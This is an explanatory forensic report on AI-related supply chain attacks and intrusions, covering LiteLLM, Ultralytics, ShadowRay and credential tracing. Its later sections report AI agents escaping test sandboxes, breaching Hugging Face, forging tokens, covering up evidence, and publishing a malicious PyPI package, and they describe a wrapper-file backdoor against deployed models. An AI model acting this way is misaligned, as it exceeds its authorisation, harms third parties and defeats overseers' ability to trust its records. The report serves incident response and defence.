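In December 2024, someone published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for running YOLO image recognition models. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the added code downloaded and ran cryptocurrency mining software when a program created a YOLO model. The code was in the package files on PyPI but not in the project's public GitHub repository.

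Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 came first, and 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 followed about 36 hours later. Because the project used Trusted Publishing, PyPI (2024) and outside researchers could consult both the attestations and Sigstore's log. The attestations for 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 were valid and named the project's own GitHub workflow. That workflow had therefore published code that was not in the official repository, so the code had almost certainly entered during the build.

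Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations because the attacker uploaded them with an API token, and PyPI accepts attestations only with uploads through Trusted Publishing. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build PyPI's attestation system, traced the token to the maintainer's account, according to Socket, a company that scans packages for malware. Repairing the build workflow would not have prevented these uploads, so the project also had to revoke the old token.

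Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, wrote in a security advisory that the attack appeared to have bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. Woodruff disagreed, and the valid attestations support him, because the signing system correctly identified the workflow that published the malware. The evidence better fits an earlier statement by Jocher, reported in TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*, that the injection happened in the deployment workflow.

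The missing attestations were a useful clue only because other recent releases had them. Many projects publish none, so for those projects a missing attestation isn't evidence of tampering. Anyone can compare releases this way without the publisher's help. For example, Google's deps.dev website now displays PyPI attestations (Martin-Jones, *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*).

### Trivy and the March upload

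The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 also used a stolen token, which the attackers got through the security scanner Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how, on 19 March, they used one of the Trivy project's service accounts to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. They also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, which runs the scanner in GitHub pipelines, so anyone who requested one of those versions by its tag got the attackers' code.

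LiteLLM more likely received the malware by installing Trivy through apt than through the redirected trivy-action tags with which Snyk starts its account of the attack. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* found that LiteLLM's scanning script ran `apt-get install trivy`, which fetched the newest version without checking its hash. LiteLLM's pipeline also ran on CircleCI, while trivy-action is made for GitHub's own pipelines. An investigator would therefore search the CircleCI output from 19 March onward for a line showing that apt installed Trivy version 0.69.4.

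LiteLLM at first suspected that someone had compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. PyPI later identified the stolen credential as an API token, which can upload files but cannot change the account's settings. The attackers used it to upload their two versions directly to PyPI on 24 March, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline.

After an upload of this kind, the registry has a new release, but the pipeline has no run that produced it and the repository has no matching code. The missing run is weaker evidence than the missing code, since somebody may have deleted the run's record. PyPI's record of the credential is better evidence because the attackers had no access to that record.

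### Comparing a package with its source

LiteLLM then had to establish whether anyone had tampered with its earlier releases. LiteLLM reports that it audited every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, both PyPI packages and Docker container images, in three steps:

1. Download the published file and compute its SHA-256 hash.
2. Scan the file for the known indicators of compromise.
3. Compare its contents with the corresponding Git commit.

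The hash only lets users confirm that their own copy is the file the auditors examined, and the scan finds only malware that resembles the March attack. The comparison with Git can also reveal unknown malware, because it finds every difference, whatever its effect.

One way to make the comparison is to list each file's path together with a hash of its contents. If P is the list for the package, G is the list for the commit and E is the set of differences that a normal build produces, the files to examine are:

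S = (P \ G) \ E

For the malicious version 1.82.8, S would contain the altered proxy file and litellm_init.pth. Deciding what belongs in E is the hard part. Builds routinely add metadata and compiled programs, and the auditor cannot compare a compiled program with source code line by line. The auditor has to rebuild the program and check that the two files are identical, but they often differ for harmless reasons, such as a stored date. The method also misses malware that the attacker put in the repository, because the package and the commit will then match.

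LiteLLM's published results cover less than LiteLLM claims in its summary. The PyPI table lists 20 versions, from 1.81.3 to 1.82.6, and only the Docker table goes back to 1.78.0. Someone who installed the PyPI package of 1.80.5 will find a clean result for the Docker image with that number, but none for the package. The image result is a poor substitute, because eight version numbers appear in both tables, and for four of them the package and an image came from different commits.

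Still, this audit is easier to trust than most publisher claims, because the packages and source code are public and anyone can repeat the comparison.

### The October release

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new protections, including a private repository for releases, Trusted Publishing, signed container images and an approval step tied to one laptop in the office. But on 21 October 2026, an attacker used this process to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

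The release contained a program that stole credentials and a backdoor that could fetch more code, and both ran whenever Python started. They sent the stolen data to www.litellm.dev, another imitation of the real domain. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to.

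*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the maintainers' final report, traces the attack to a mistake in May. The table combines this report with the times in *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) and the domain's registration date from *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the incident. The last column gives the kind of record that would show each step.

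| Time (UTC) | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM commits a file containing a master key to a public repository, then overwrites the commit but does not revoke the key | The overwritten commit |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter LiteLLM's Agent Platform and takes a GitHub token | The platform's access log |
| 10 October, 22:11–22:12 | The attacker runs workflows that steal two engineers' tokens, and deletes the runs minutes later | Commits on temporary branches, audit log |
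| 13 October | Somebody registers litellm.dev | Domain registration |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and changes the source of the release | Audit log, Git history |
| 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes 1.107.0 to PyPI | PyPI's upload record |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes container images | Image registries |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs | Audit log |
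| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack | Public report on GitHub |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release | PyPI's own records |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker Hub images | Image registry |

The Agent Platform was an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code, so it needed a GitHub token. LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted token belonging to an owner of the GitHub organisation. GitHub treats such a token as having passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker never had to supply a second code, even for sensitive actions.

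The attacker first tried to change the release repository through the normal approval process and failed. They then used the owner's token to override the protections and pointed the pipeline at Berri-AI/litellm, a repository they controlled. The real repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. One stolen token started the release and another approved it. LiteLLM normally required the laptop-bound approval, but it had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to release bug fixes faster. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. They believe the attacker used several tokens to leave a less conspicuous trail in the audit logs.

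Deleting the run records removed the output of those builds but left other signs that they had happened. The published timeline gives the time of each deletion to the minute, so some other record of the deletions must have survived, most likely GitHub's audit log. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before* (Zanki, 2026) also reported the workflows of 10 October on the day the maintainers published their final report. A workflow's instructions can survive in the commit that contained them even after someone deletes the run, but they show only what the workflow was designed to steal, and without the output it is harder to establish what it actually sent. LiteLLM traced every token it thought the attacker could have reached, then decided to revoke every token on every internal system and vendor platform.

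### What outsiders could learn from the files

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the release with LiteLLM's public source code. The Git tag v1.107.0, which should mark the code behind the release, pointed to a commit from 06:59 UTC whose settings file gave the version as 1.108.0. The release did not match that commit. A reviewer who compared only the release and the tagged commit would have had to separate the malware from nearly two hours of ordinary changes.

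Singh instead looked for the closest commit and found one from 08:50. Five files in the source distribution, the archive of source code that accompanies a release, differed from it. Four had gained a harmless line that earlier, legitimate releases also contained. The fifth was the settings file, which had gained this one:

`data = "cook"`

The line made the build tool copy a folder named cook into each wheel, the ready-to-install form of a package. The folder held the malware and was absent from the source distribution. Someone who checked only the source distribution would have seen one odd setting and missed the three extra files in the wheels: cook.pth, cook.py and sitecustomize.py. A comparison therefore has to cover the files that people install.

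The match also helps date the attack. If the commit's timestamp is right, the attacker copied LiteLLM's code no earlier than 08:50, less than three hours before the release.

### What the valid signature showed

LiteLLM had been signing its container images with the tool Cosign since March, and it gave users a command to check each image against its public key. In October LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious images, so they would presumably have passed this check. A valid signature meant that the image came from a system holding LiteLLM's key and that nobody had altered it since. Users could not tell from the signature whether the code was LiteLLM's, or whether the engineers themselves had used their accounts to start and approve the release.

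Cornelißen (2026) writes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that both the signature and the origin looked correct. But the build records for the container image listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A person could easily overlook the extra hyphen, but a program that required an exact match with BerriAI/litellm would have rejected the image. Users who verify releases automatically should check the source repository as well as the signature.

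This works only if the record shows where the code came from. A PyPI attestation identifies the workflow that published a file. If that workflow fetches its code from a different repository, as LiteLLM's did, the attestation can correctly name the official workflow without revealing the other repository.

For the same reason, Trusted Publishing does not stop an attacker who can change the publishing workflow. The October attacker could, and PyPI accepted what the workflow produced. Trusted Publishing does stop an attacker who has only a stolen upload token, provided the project has revoked its old tokens. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, published by Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing product, overstates the protection when it argues that Trusted Publishing prevents an attacker from publishing malware through a compromised developer account.

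LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and reports that it moved to keyless signing in November. With keyless signing, a service issues the workflow a short-lived certificate, so there is no stored key that an attacker could copy and use to sign images elsewhere. Sigstore's public log also normally keeps an entry for each signature, even if someone deletes the build run. But a hijacked pipeline would still get a valid certificate, so keyless signing alone would not have stopped the October release.

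### How far to trust a publisher's investigation

LiteLLM's final report on the October attack, released on 23 October, traced it to the leaked master key and the token stored in the Agent Platform. This corrected the company's explanation from two days earlier. On 21 October, LiteLLM had reported finding an unexpected user account on an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. It believed the attacker had broken in, probably through a recently patched flaw, and taken GitHub tokens from the server's logs. That explanation was plausible because LiteLLM had seen Claude Code include users' GitHub tokens in responses that such a server might log.

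The company had said that it had not confirmed how the attacker got in, and it left the old text online with a notice that parts were inaccurate. Even so, anyone who took the first account as settled would have looked for the wrong weakness. The details that users needed most urgently, the affected version and the times at which PyPI and Docker Hub served it, were the same in both accounts. Such details can also be wrong at first, as LiteLLM's 40-minute estimate in March was far too short. Users should act on the list of affected files at once but treat the first explanation of the cause as provisional.

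Outsiders can check some parts of the final report. The master key appeared in a public repository, PyPI's records show the upload time, and anyone with a copy of the package can repeat Singh's comparison. The entry into the Agent Platform on 10 October is harder to check because the evidence for it is mainly in LiteLLM's own systems. The account is still fairly credible, since it fits the public evidence and a company trying to protect its reputation would be unlikely to invent its own failure to revoke a key it had identified for revocation. However, the account may be incomplete.

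An outside investigator helps if they can see the original logs. In March, Dholakia and Jaff reported that LiteLLM was working with Mandiant, Google's security firm, to confirm the source of the attack and verify the code. A customer can ask what period such a review covered, which logs were missing, and whether the investigator or the publisher wrote the conclusions.

LiteLLM's incident post of 21 October assured users that all previous versions were safe, but two days later the company reported that the attacker had had owner access since 10 October. Singh found that 1.106.2 and two release candidates of 1.107.0 were clean. For any other release from that period, somebody has to read the commits as well as compare the package with the code in Git, because the attacker could have changed that code too.

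## Model-serving tools, data pipelines and the credentials they hold

A company that installs only genuine software releases can still lose its data, because attackers also break in through the servers it runs and the files its pipelines process. Evidence of these break-ins is in the company's own services. Those services tend to hold valuable credentials, so a reviewer who finds a break-in also has to work out which other systems the attacker reached with them.

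### What these services normally record

Most logging in an AI service exists to show its operators whether it is fast, available and within budget.

| Service | Usual records | Usual gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | Requests, tokens, response times, errors | Programs that the server process started |
| Cluster scheduler | Each job's command, machines, start, end and outcome | What the job read or sent |
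| AI gateway | Which user's key called which model, and the cost | Use of the provider keys outside the gateway |
| Data pipeline | Task times, retries, rows read and written | Whether anyone changed the values in those rows |

One exploit barely changes a model server's request count or response times. If a server handles 500,000 requests a day and a single extra request exploits a flaw, the count rises by 0.0002 per cent. Dashboards often show the 95th percentile of response times, the time within which 95 per cent of requests finish, and one slow request in half a million doesn't move it. Similarly, if an attacker changes the labels on 500 of a million training examples, the pipeline still reads and writes a million rows and reports success.

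An intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, carried out by OpenAI's AI agents, shows how ordinary an attack can look in a request log. According to OpenAI, an agent published a dataset that made Hugging Face's processing worker open its own local files. A request to preview the first rows then returned the worker's environment variables, including credentials. Process events would not have helped at that stage, because the agent had not yet run a command. Records from the worker became useful once the agent ran commands there. Elastic, which sells security monitoring, matches the stages of the intrusion to detection rules for behaviour such as a data worker starting a shell or a download tool.

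### Ray and the ShadowRay campaigns

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads computing jobs across a cluster. The ShadowRay attacks took advantage of its Jobs interface, which let anyone who could reach it run commands without a password. Ray's maintainers consider this a design feature, not a vulnerability, because they intend Ray only for closed networks. They had not patched the disputed flaw, CVE-2023-48022, by November 2025, so a reviewer learns little from checking the Ray version. Checking whether outsiders could reach the dashboard's port (8265 by default) is more useful, and cloud audit logs can help because they record changes to firewall rules.

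The security company Oligo reported the first campaign in March 2024, after attackers had compromised thousands of exposed servers. OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* dates that wave from September 2023 to March 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo found in early November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The first campaign therefore ran for about six months before Oligo exposed it, and the second for perhaps 14 months. Any one cluster may have been compromised for much less time, and some victims may have noticed and told nobody.

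Lumelsky and Elbaz found much of their evidence in the compromised clusters' dashboards, which were open to the internet. Ray's job history listed the commands the attackers had submitted, and the job output included error messages from the ones that failed. The attackers also read these messages and used them to correct their code.

The attackers began with a job that only contacted a unique address under oast.fun, a free service that reports such contacts to whoever created the address. They used these reports to learn which clusters would run their commands. A reviewer can search the job history and DNS logs for that domain, though a company's own security testers may use the same service. Later jobs ran the malware on every machine in the cluster and opened remote-control sessions, one of which lasted 22 hours.

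The attackers' main purpose was to mine cryptocurrency, and Ray's usage figures didn't reliably show it. In one case, programs were using 23.9 GB of GPU memory while the dashboard showed the GPUs as 0 per cent busy. Some of the attackers' code also used only 60 per cent of a cluster's processors to attract less attention. A reviewer should compare the scheduler's figures with the GPU driver's, which also cover programs that Ray doesn't track.

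The attackers called one mining program dns-filter and disguised other processes as kworker, a normal part of Linux. A search for suspicious process names would miss both. However, a genuine kworker has no program file on disk, and a DNS filter does not need to connect to pool.supportxmr.com, where the miners sent their work. The miners encrypted their traffic and used the same port as secure websites, so the domain name in the DNS log reveals more than the connection does.

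Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers also stole a database password from a job's environment variables and settings files. On another server, the attackers had access to a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets. The report says only that they could have taken the models, and job records rarely show whether attackers did. By default, Ray also keeps its job history on the cluster, so the history disappears when the company shuts the cluster down.

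### The LiteLLM gateway flaw and PostgreSQL

The best evidence of attacks using CVE-2026-42208, a flaw that LiteLLM disclosed in its gateway in 2026, was in a database. The gateway checks the key in each request's Authorization header against a PostgreSQL database. In versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, a sender without a valid key could alter the database command with a specially written header, a technique called SQL injection. The attacker could then read whatever data the database's permissions allowed, which in a gateway may include the keys for model providers.

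The gateway's usage records are unlikely to show such an attack. A request that fails the key check never reaches a model, so it adds nothing to the token count or the bill. Web server logs might show a burst of refused requests, but they normally leave out the Authorization header because it contains keys.

LiteLLM advised anyone whose gateway had been reachable from an untrusted network to review their "Postgres query history" and supplied a query for doing so. PostgreSQL does not keep a complete query history by default, but it has several partial records.

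| Record | On by default? | What it would show of an injected command |
|---|---|---|
| Log of all statements | No | Full text and time |
| Error log | Yes | Text of commands that failed |
| Current activity view | Yes | The latest command on each open connection |
| pg_stat_statements | No | The command's general form, with totals for runs and rows |
| Write-ahead log | Yes | Changes to data, but not reads |

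With default settings, the log may therefore contain an attacker's failed attempts but not the successful ones. The failures are still worth looking for, because an attacker who doesn't know the database's structure will usually make mistakes. A syntax error in the key lookup is suspicious in itself, since the gateway sends the same command every time.

The supplied query most likely depends on pg_stat_statements, an optional extension that some hosted database services load in advance. It groups commands that differ only in their values, replacing each value with a numbered placeholder. A normal key lookup might appear as:

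`SELECT * FROM keys WHERE token = $1`

An injected command has a different structure, so it gets its own entry, perhaps ending in `WHERE token = $1 OR $2 = $3`. The row total can show how many rows it returned. If a lookup that should find at most one key ran once and returned 900 rows, that is strong evidence of theft. The extension does not record who sent the command or when each run took place, so the reviewer has to look for the time and address in the web server's log.

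An empty result is useful only if the extension was running throughout the exposure window. If an administrator installed it after reading LiteLLM's notice, the query would find nothing from before that day. A database crash also empties the extension's list of commands. By default, the list holds only 5,000 distinct commands, and when it is full the extension discards those that ran least often. An attacker's command may have run only once, so it would be among the first discarded. Recent versions of PostgreSQL count these discards and record when someone last reset the statistics, so the reviewer should check both.

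### Finding a changed dataset or model file

Attackers who can write to a data store may change a training set instead of stealing it. A reviewer looks for the change by comparing file hashes, the data store's object versions, the pipeline's job records and the access log.

Suppose a company keeps a training set of 1,000 files in S3 and recorded the hash of each one on 3 June. On 20 June it suspects tampering. It computes the hashes again and finds that 12 files have changed. Object versions, the earlier copies that S3 keeps if the owner has switched versioning on, show when someone overwrote each file. Job records show that a nightly cleaning job was writing to 11 of them at those times. The other file changed at 03:12 on 14 June, when no job was running. The writes that need explaining are:

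U = W \ J

A write is unexplained if it appears in the version history but matches no known job. The access log can then show which key made the unexplained write, provided the company had turned on logging for individual files. The 11 matched files are not necessarily safe, because if an attacker changed the cleaning job's code or controlled the machine it ran on, the tampered files will also match the job's records.

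File hashes also change for harmless reasons, such as when a job sorts or recompresses the data. To avoid these false alarms, the reviewer can hash each row and compare the two collections of hashes, ignoring their order. If the file from 14 June has 50,000 rows and only 40 differ, someone can read all 40. Job records also show which models the company trained on the altered file between 14 June and its repair.

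The original hashes are most trustworthy if the company stored them somewhere that could not be accessed with the data store's keys, because an attacker who can overwrite both a file and its recorded hash can make them match. Without versioning or recorded hashes, the company needs a backup or a copy left on a training machine to compare the files against.

Model files need similar checks. Hugging Face stores each model in a repository with a commit history, and its download tool puts the commit's identifier in the local folder's name. That name can show which version a machine loaded, even if the program only asked for the newest. The folder may also contain the malware itself. In an advisory on the malicious repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) tells users to remove the repository from these cached folders, but a reviewer should copy the folders first.

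Checking the model's weights alone is not enough. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, changed the output of 15 deployed models without touching their weights. They altered two text files: a wrapper, which builds the prompt and formats the answer, and a settings file. The hidden behaviour starts only if two conditions hold:

HMACₖ(marker) = a and SHA256(N(W)) = h

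The marker is a harmless-looking phrase in the wrapper W, k is a secret key, and HMAC is a hash that only someone with the key can compute. N removes comments and extra spaces from the wrapper, and the settings file stores the expected values a and h. Someone who inspects either file alone is therefore less likely to notice the attack. However, the key must be present where the model runs, so an outsider who only publishes the files cannot easily activate the attack.

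The safest check is to hash every file in the model's folder, including scripts, templates and settings, and compare the hashes with the publisher's commit. This detects only changes made after publication. Catching a model that was malicious from the start, as in SynthChain's tampered-model scenario, requires testing its behaviour.

A reviewer should also compare hashes instead of names, because a cache can hold the wrong file under a trusted name. OpenAI found that its agents had stored their own version of a container image in an internal cache under the genuine image's name. Later requests for that image could have received the agents' version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run it.

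### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. They escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the first disclosure of files from a production worker to 11 July 2026, a Saturday. By 13 July the agents had:

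- run code on 41 dataset workers and gained full control of at least one production machine
- obtained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and created a privileged container in another
- taken credentials for cloud accounts, the company's VPN, its code repositories and its messaging platform
- downloaded four private code repositories

According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test. The agents also read operational records of search queries.

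The agents controlled the workers with a script that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face. These regular requests, up to 720 an hour, should stand out in a timing test. But a reviewer who applied the test only to rare domains would have missed them, because Hugging Face's dataset workers would normally contact Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Several related signals together exposed the compromise. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later report, adds that several tools had produced signals during the attack, but the system failed to connect them or raise their severity in time. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident, explains in an article for SANS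 that each probe on its own fell below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend may have added to the delay.

OpenAI took longer to connect its agents to the attack. On 27 June, before the intrusion, a monitoring tool had flagged agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and decided they did not need to stop it. A separate alert on 19 July led to a new investigation. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. The credentials linked the two companies' investigations when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also seen the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its records.

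Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions the intruding agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, and published its technical account as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). By noze's count, 7,677 of the actions (44 per cent) took place on 11 July. Much of the detail came from the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face retrieved from an outside server they had used as a base and matched to its platform logs. Few victims have such evidence. Even with these logs, a simple text search found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as the company found after working out how the agents had encoded their data.

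Network traffic records helped limit the estimate of what data was taken. According to noze, they ruled out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read. These records show the size of a transfer but not its contents, so they are weak evidence of whether credentials were taken, since credentials are only a few bytes long. They also do not cover files that left by a normal route. OpenAI reports that one agent downloaded a private 731 MB file with a token forged from Hugging Face's signing material, and that download could have looked like authorised use.

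The two companies' accounts seem to conflict over whether source code was changed. noze describes a review that found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI reports that an agent modified a private repository, opened a draft proposal and made the pipeline run code that contacted an outside server. Someone deleted the branch without merging it, so both accounts can be correct if the review covered only what remained. The audit log and the record of the pipeline run should still show the agent's actions.

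Outsiders also found some evidence. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) catalogues 544 objects from two public repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen data. The company retrieved 510 of them. The objects cover less than nine hours of the campaign. HiddenLayer found no trace of how the agents first got in, but does not take this as evidence against Hugging Face's account.

Reconstruction also could not establish whether some machines were clean. Lee writes that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because responders could not tell the test's scattered code from real hidden malware. Rebuilding such a machine is quicker and safer than proving it clean.

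### Following a stolen credential

The reviewer starts with every key that the compromised process could read, even if nothing shows that it read them. Keys may be in environment variables, settings files, source code or the command lines of running programs. Cloud machines also have a metadata service, which gives temporary credentials to programs running on them. If K₀ is the list of keys on the host, the search grows like this:

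Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ ∪ {keys that someone holding a key in Kₙ could read}

The search ends when a round adds no new keys. The company should replace every key on the final list. To reconstruct the attack, the reviewer follows only the keys that somebody actually used.

Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes a May 2026 attack on a public server running Marimo, a programming notebook. The attacker took two cloud credentials from the server and used them from 11 network addresses to fetch an SSH key from Amazon's store for secrets, then copied data from a PostgreSQL database, all in under an hour. A list of the keys on the notebook server would not have included the SSH key. Searching logs by the cloud credentials' identifiers is better than searching for one suspicious address, which could have missed most of the activity.

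For each key, the reviewer compares its use before and after the theft. Suppose a nightly job has always used a key from one address to write files to a single folder. If the key is then used from another address to list every storage bucket in the account, both the address and the action are new. A new action matters even when the address is familiar, because an attacker on the compromised machine uses that machine's address. Investigators documented this kind of exploration of cloud accounts after the March attacks (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*).

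AWS logs make some of these links easy to follow. When someone uses a key to request temporary credentials, the log entry normally includes the new key's identifier, which the reviewer can search for next. By default, AWS also records reads from its secrets store, but not reads of files in S3. Temporary credentials from a machine's metadata service should rarely be used from outside the company's network. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports one such use at 17:33 UTC on 11 July.

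Model providers' records are often less detailed, and may show only how many tokens each key used with each model. These totals can still reveal use of a key outside an AI gateway if the key is stored only there, because the provider's total should match the gateway's. Suppose the provider charged for 4.1 million tokens last week and the gateway forwarded 3.6 million. Somebody may have used the key elsewhere for the other 500,000. Retries and lost log entries can also cause a gap, so the reviewer should compare it with the gap in a normal week.

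A stolen signing key is harder to trace, because the attacker can use it to create valid tokens that appear on no list of stolen credentials. According to noze, this happened at Hugging Face. The reviewer can treat a token as forged if a service accepted it but the company's own system didn't issue it. This requires both systems to log an identifier for each token, and many don't. Revoking the forged tokens is not enough. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found signing material left over from the earlier attack and used it to create a new administrator token.

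People other than the original thief may also have the stolen credentials. HiddenLayer found a working AWS credential in one of the public repositories, along with a database credential that had no expiry date. The AWS credential was issued at 18:01 on 11 July and expired at 00:13 the next morning, so a log search for its use can end at that time. Anyone who found the database credential could have used it until someone replaced it.

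### Mercor and the missing link

Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, was the first organisation to confirm publicly that the March LiteLLM compromise had affected it. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* and Fortune (2026) both report the confirmation. Fortune also cites unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects may have been exposed.

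A group called Lapsus$ claimed the theft and posted samples. Data Phoenix reports that the samples appeared to include data from Slack, and that Mercor's spokesperson declined to confirm whether the LiteLLM incident was connected to the group's claims. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) treats the LiteLLM attack as the direct cause of the data exposure and reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor. The OECD summary is AI-generated and is weaker evidence than the company's own statement.

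Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack reached the company, but this does not establish how anyone obtained the data that Lapsus$ posted. To link the attack to that data, an investigator would need to show that a machine at Mercor ran LiteLLM version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, that the malware could read a particular credential there, and that someone later used that credential, or another obtained with it, to reach the systems that held the data.

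## Large-scale review of AI agent transcripts and log reading by language models

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. The transcript is the saved text of this loop, including the agent's instructions, every command and result, and often the reasoning the model wrote in between. A transcript is therefore a log, and a company that runs agents can search it months later like any other log.

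Suppose an agent uploads a file to PyPI. A network log would show when the machine connected to PyPI and how much encrypted data it sent. The transcript would show the upload command, PyPI's reply and the agent's stated reason for the upload. If the agent wrote the file in the same session, the transcript would probably show the file's contents too. These entries are already in sequence, so a reviewer doesn't need a join key to connect them.

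Transcripts also have gaps. If a command starts a program that runs in the background for an hour, the transcript contains the command and whatever the program printed, but only process and network events can show what else the program did. Some transcripts are also false. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents as critical security systems, because agents have started covering up evidence of misbehaviour.

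### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own model, Claude, had done anything similar during tests of its hacking ability. In these tests, Claude tries to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had intended the tests to run without an internet connection.

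Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search. AI agents searched the transcripts of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day and identified three incidents on the second. In each, Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems while trying to complete its exercise.

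That search missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's systems. The July post had dated the earliest incidents to April.

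Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 per cent) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

| Search | Transcripts | New incidents | Runs involved |
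|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | 3 | 6 |
| August, the missed set | Not published | 1 | 1 |
| Wider search, reported on 9 September | About 481 million | 0 | 0 |

A run is one attempt at an exercise, and an incident can include several runs. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, so Anthropic counts them as one incident. The other three incidents involved one run each, for a total of seven.

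The UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own tests, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent was responsible for most of them. None of these runs is among Anthropic's seven.

Anthropic already knew about all four cases before it started its largest search, although Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, writes that finding them required scanning 481 million transcripts. The largest search is useful mainly as evidence that there were few other serious cases, and its value depends on how many such cases it would have missed.

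Before July, Anthropic monitored some of its riskiest tests as they ran, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The document does not give the sample's size. A random sample of 1 per cent would have had about a 7 per cent chance of including any of the seven runs.

### The mlflow-ui package

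In one of the July incidents, a supply chain attack, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during an exercise. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public malware database, names the package as mlflow-ui, which imitates the name of MLflow, a popular tool for managing machine learning projects. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. Anthropic first gave the time as about 90 minutes in its September assessment and corrected it the next day.

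In that time the package ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials to the package, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. Reviewers often discount installations by security scanners because scanners run malware on purpose. This case shows that reviewers should still check which credentials the scanner could read.

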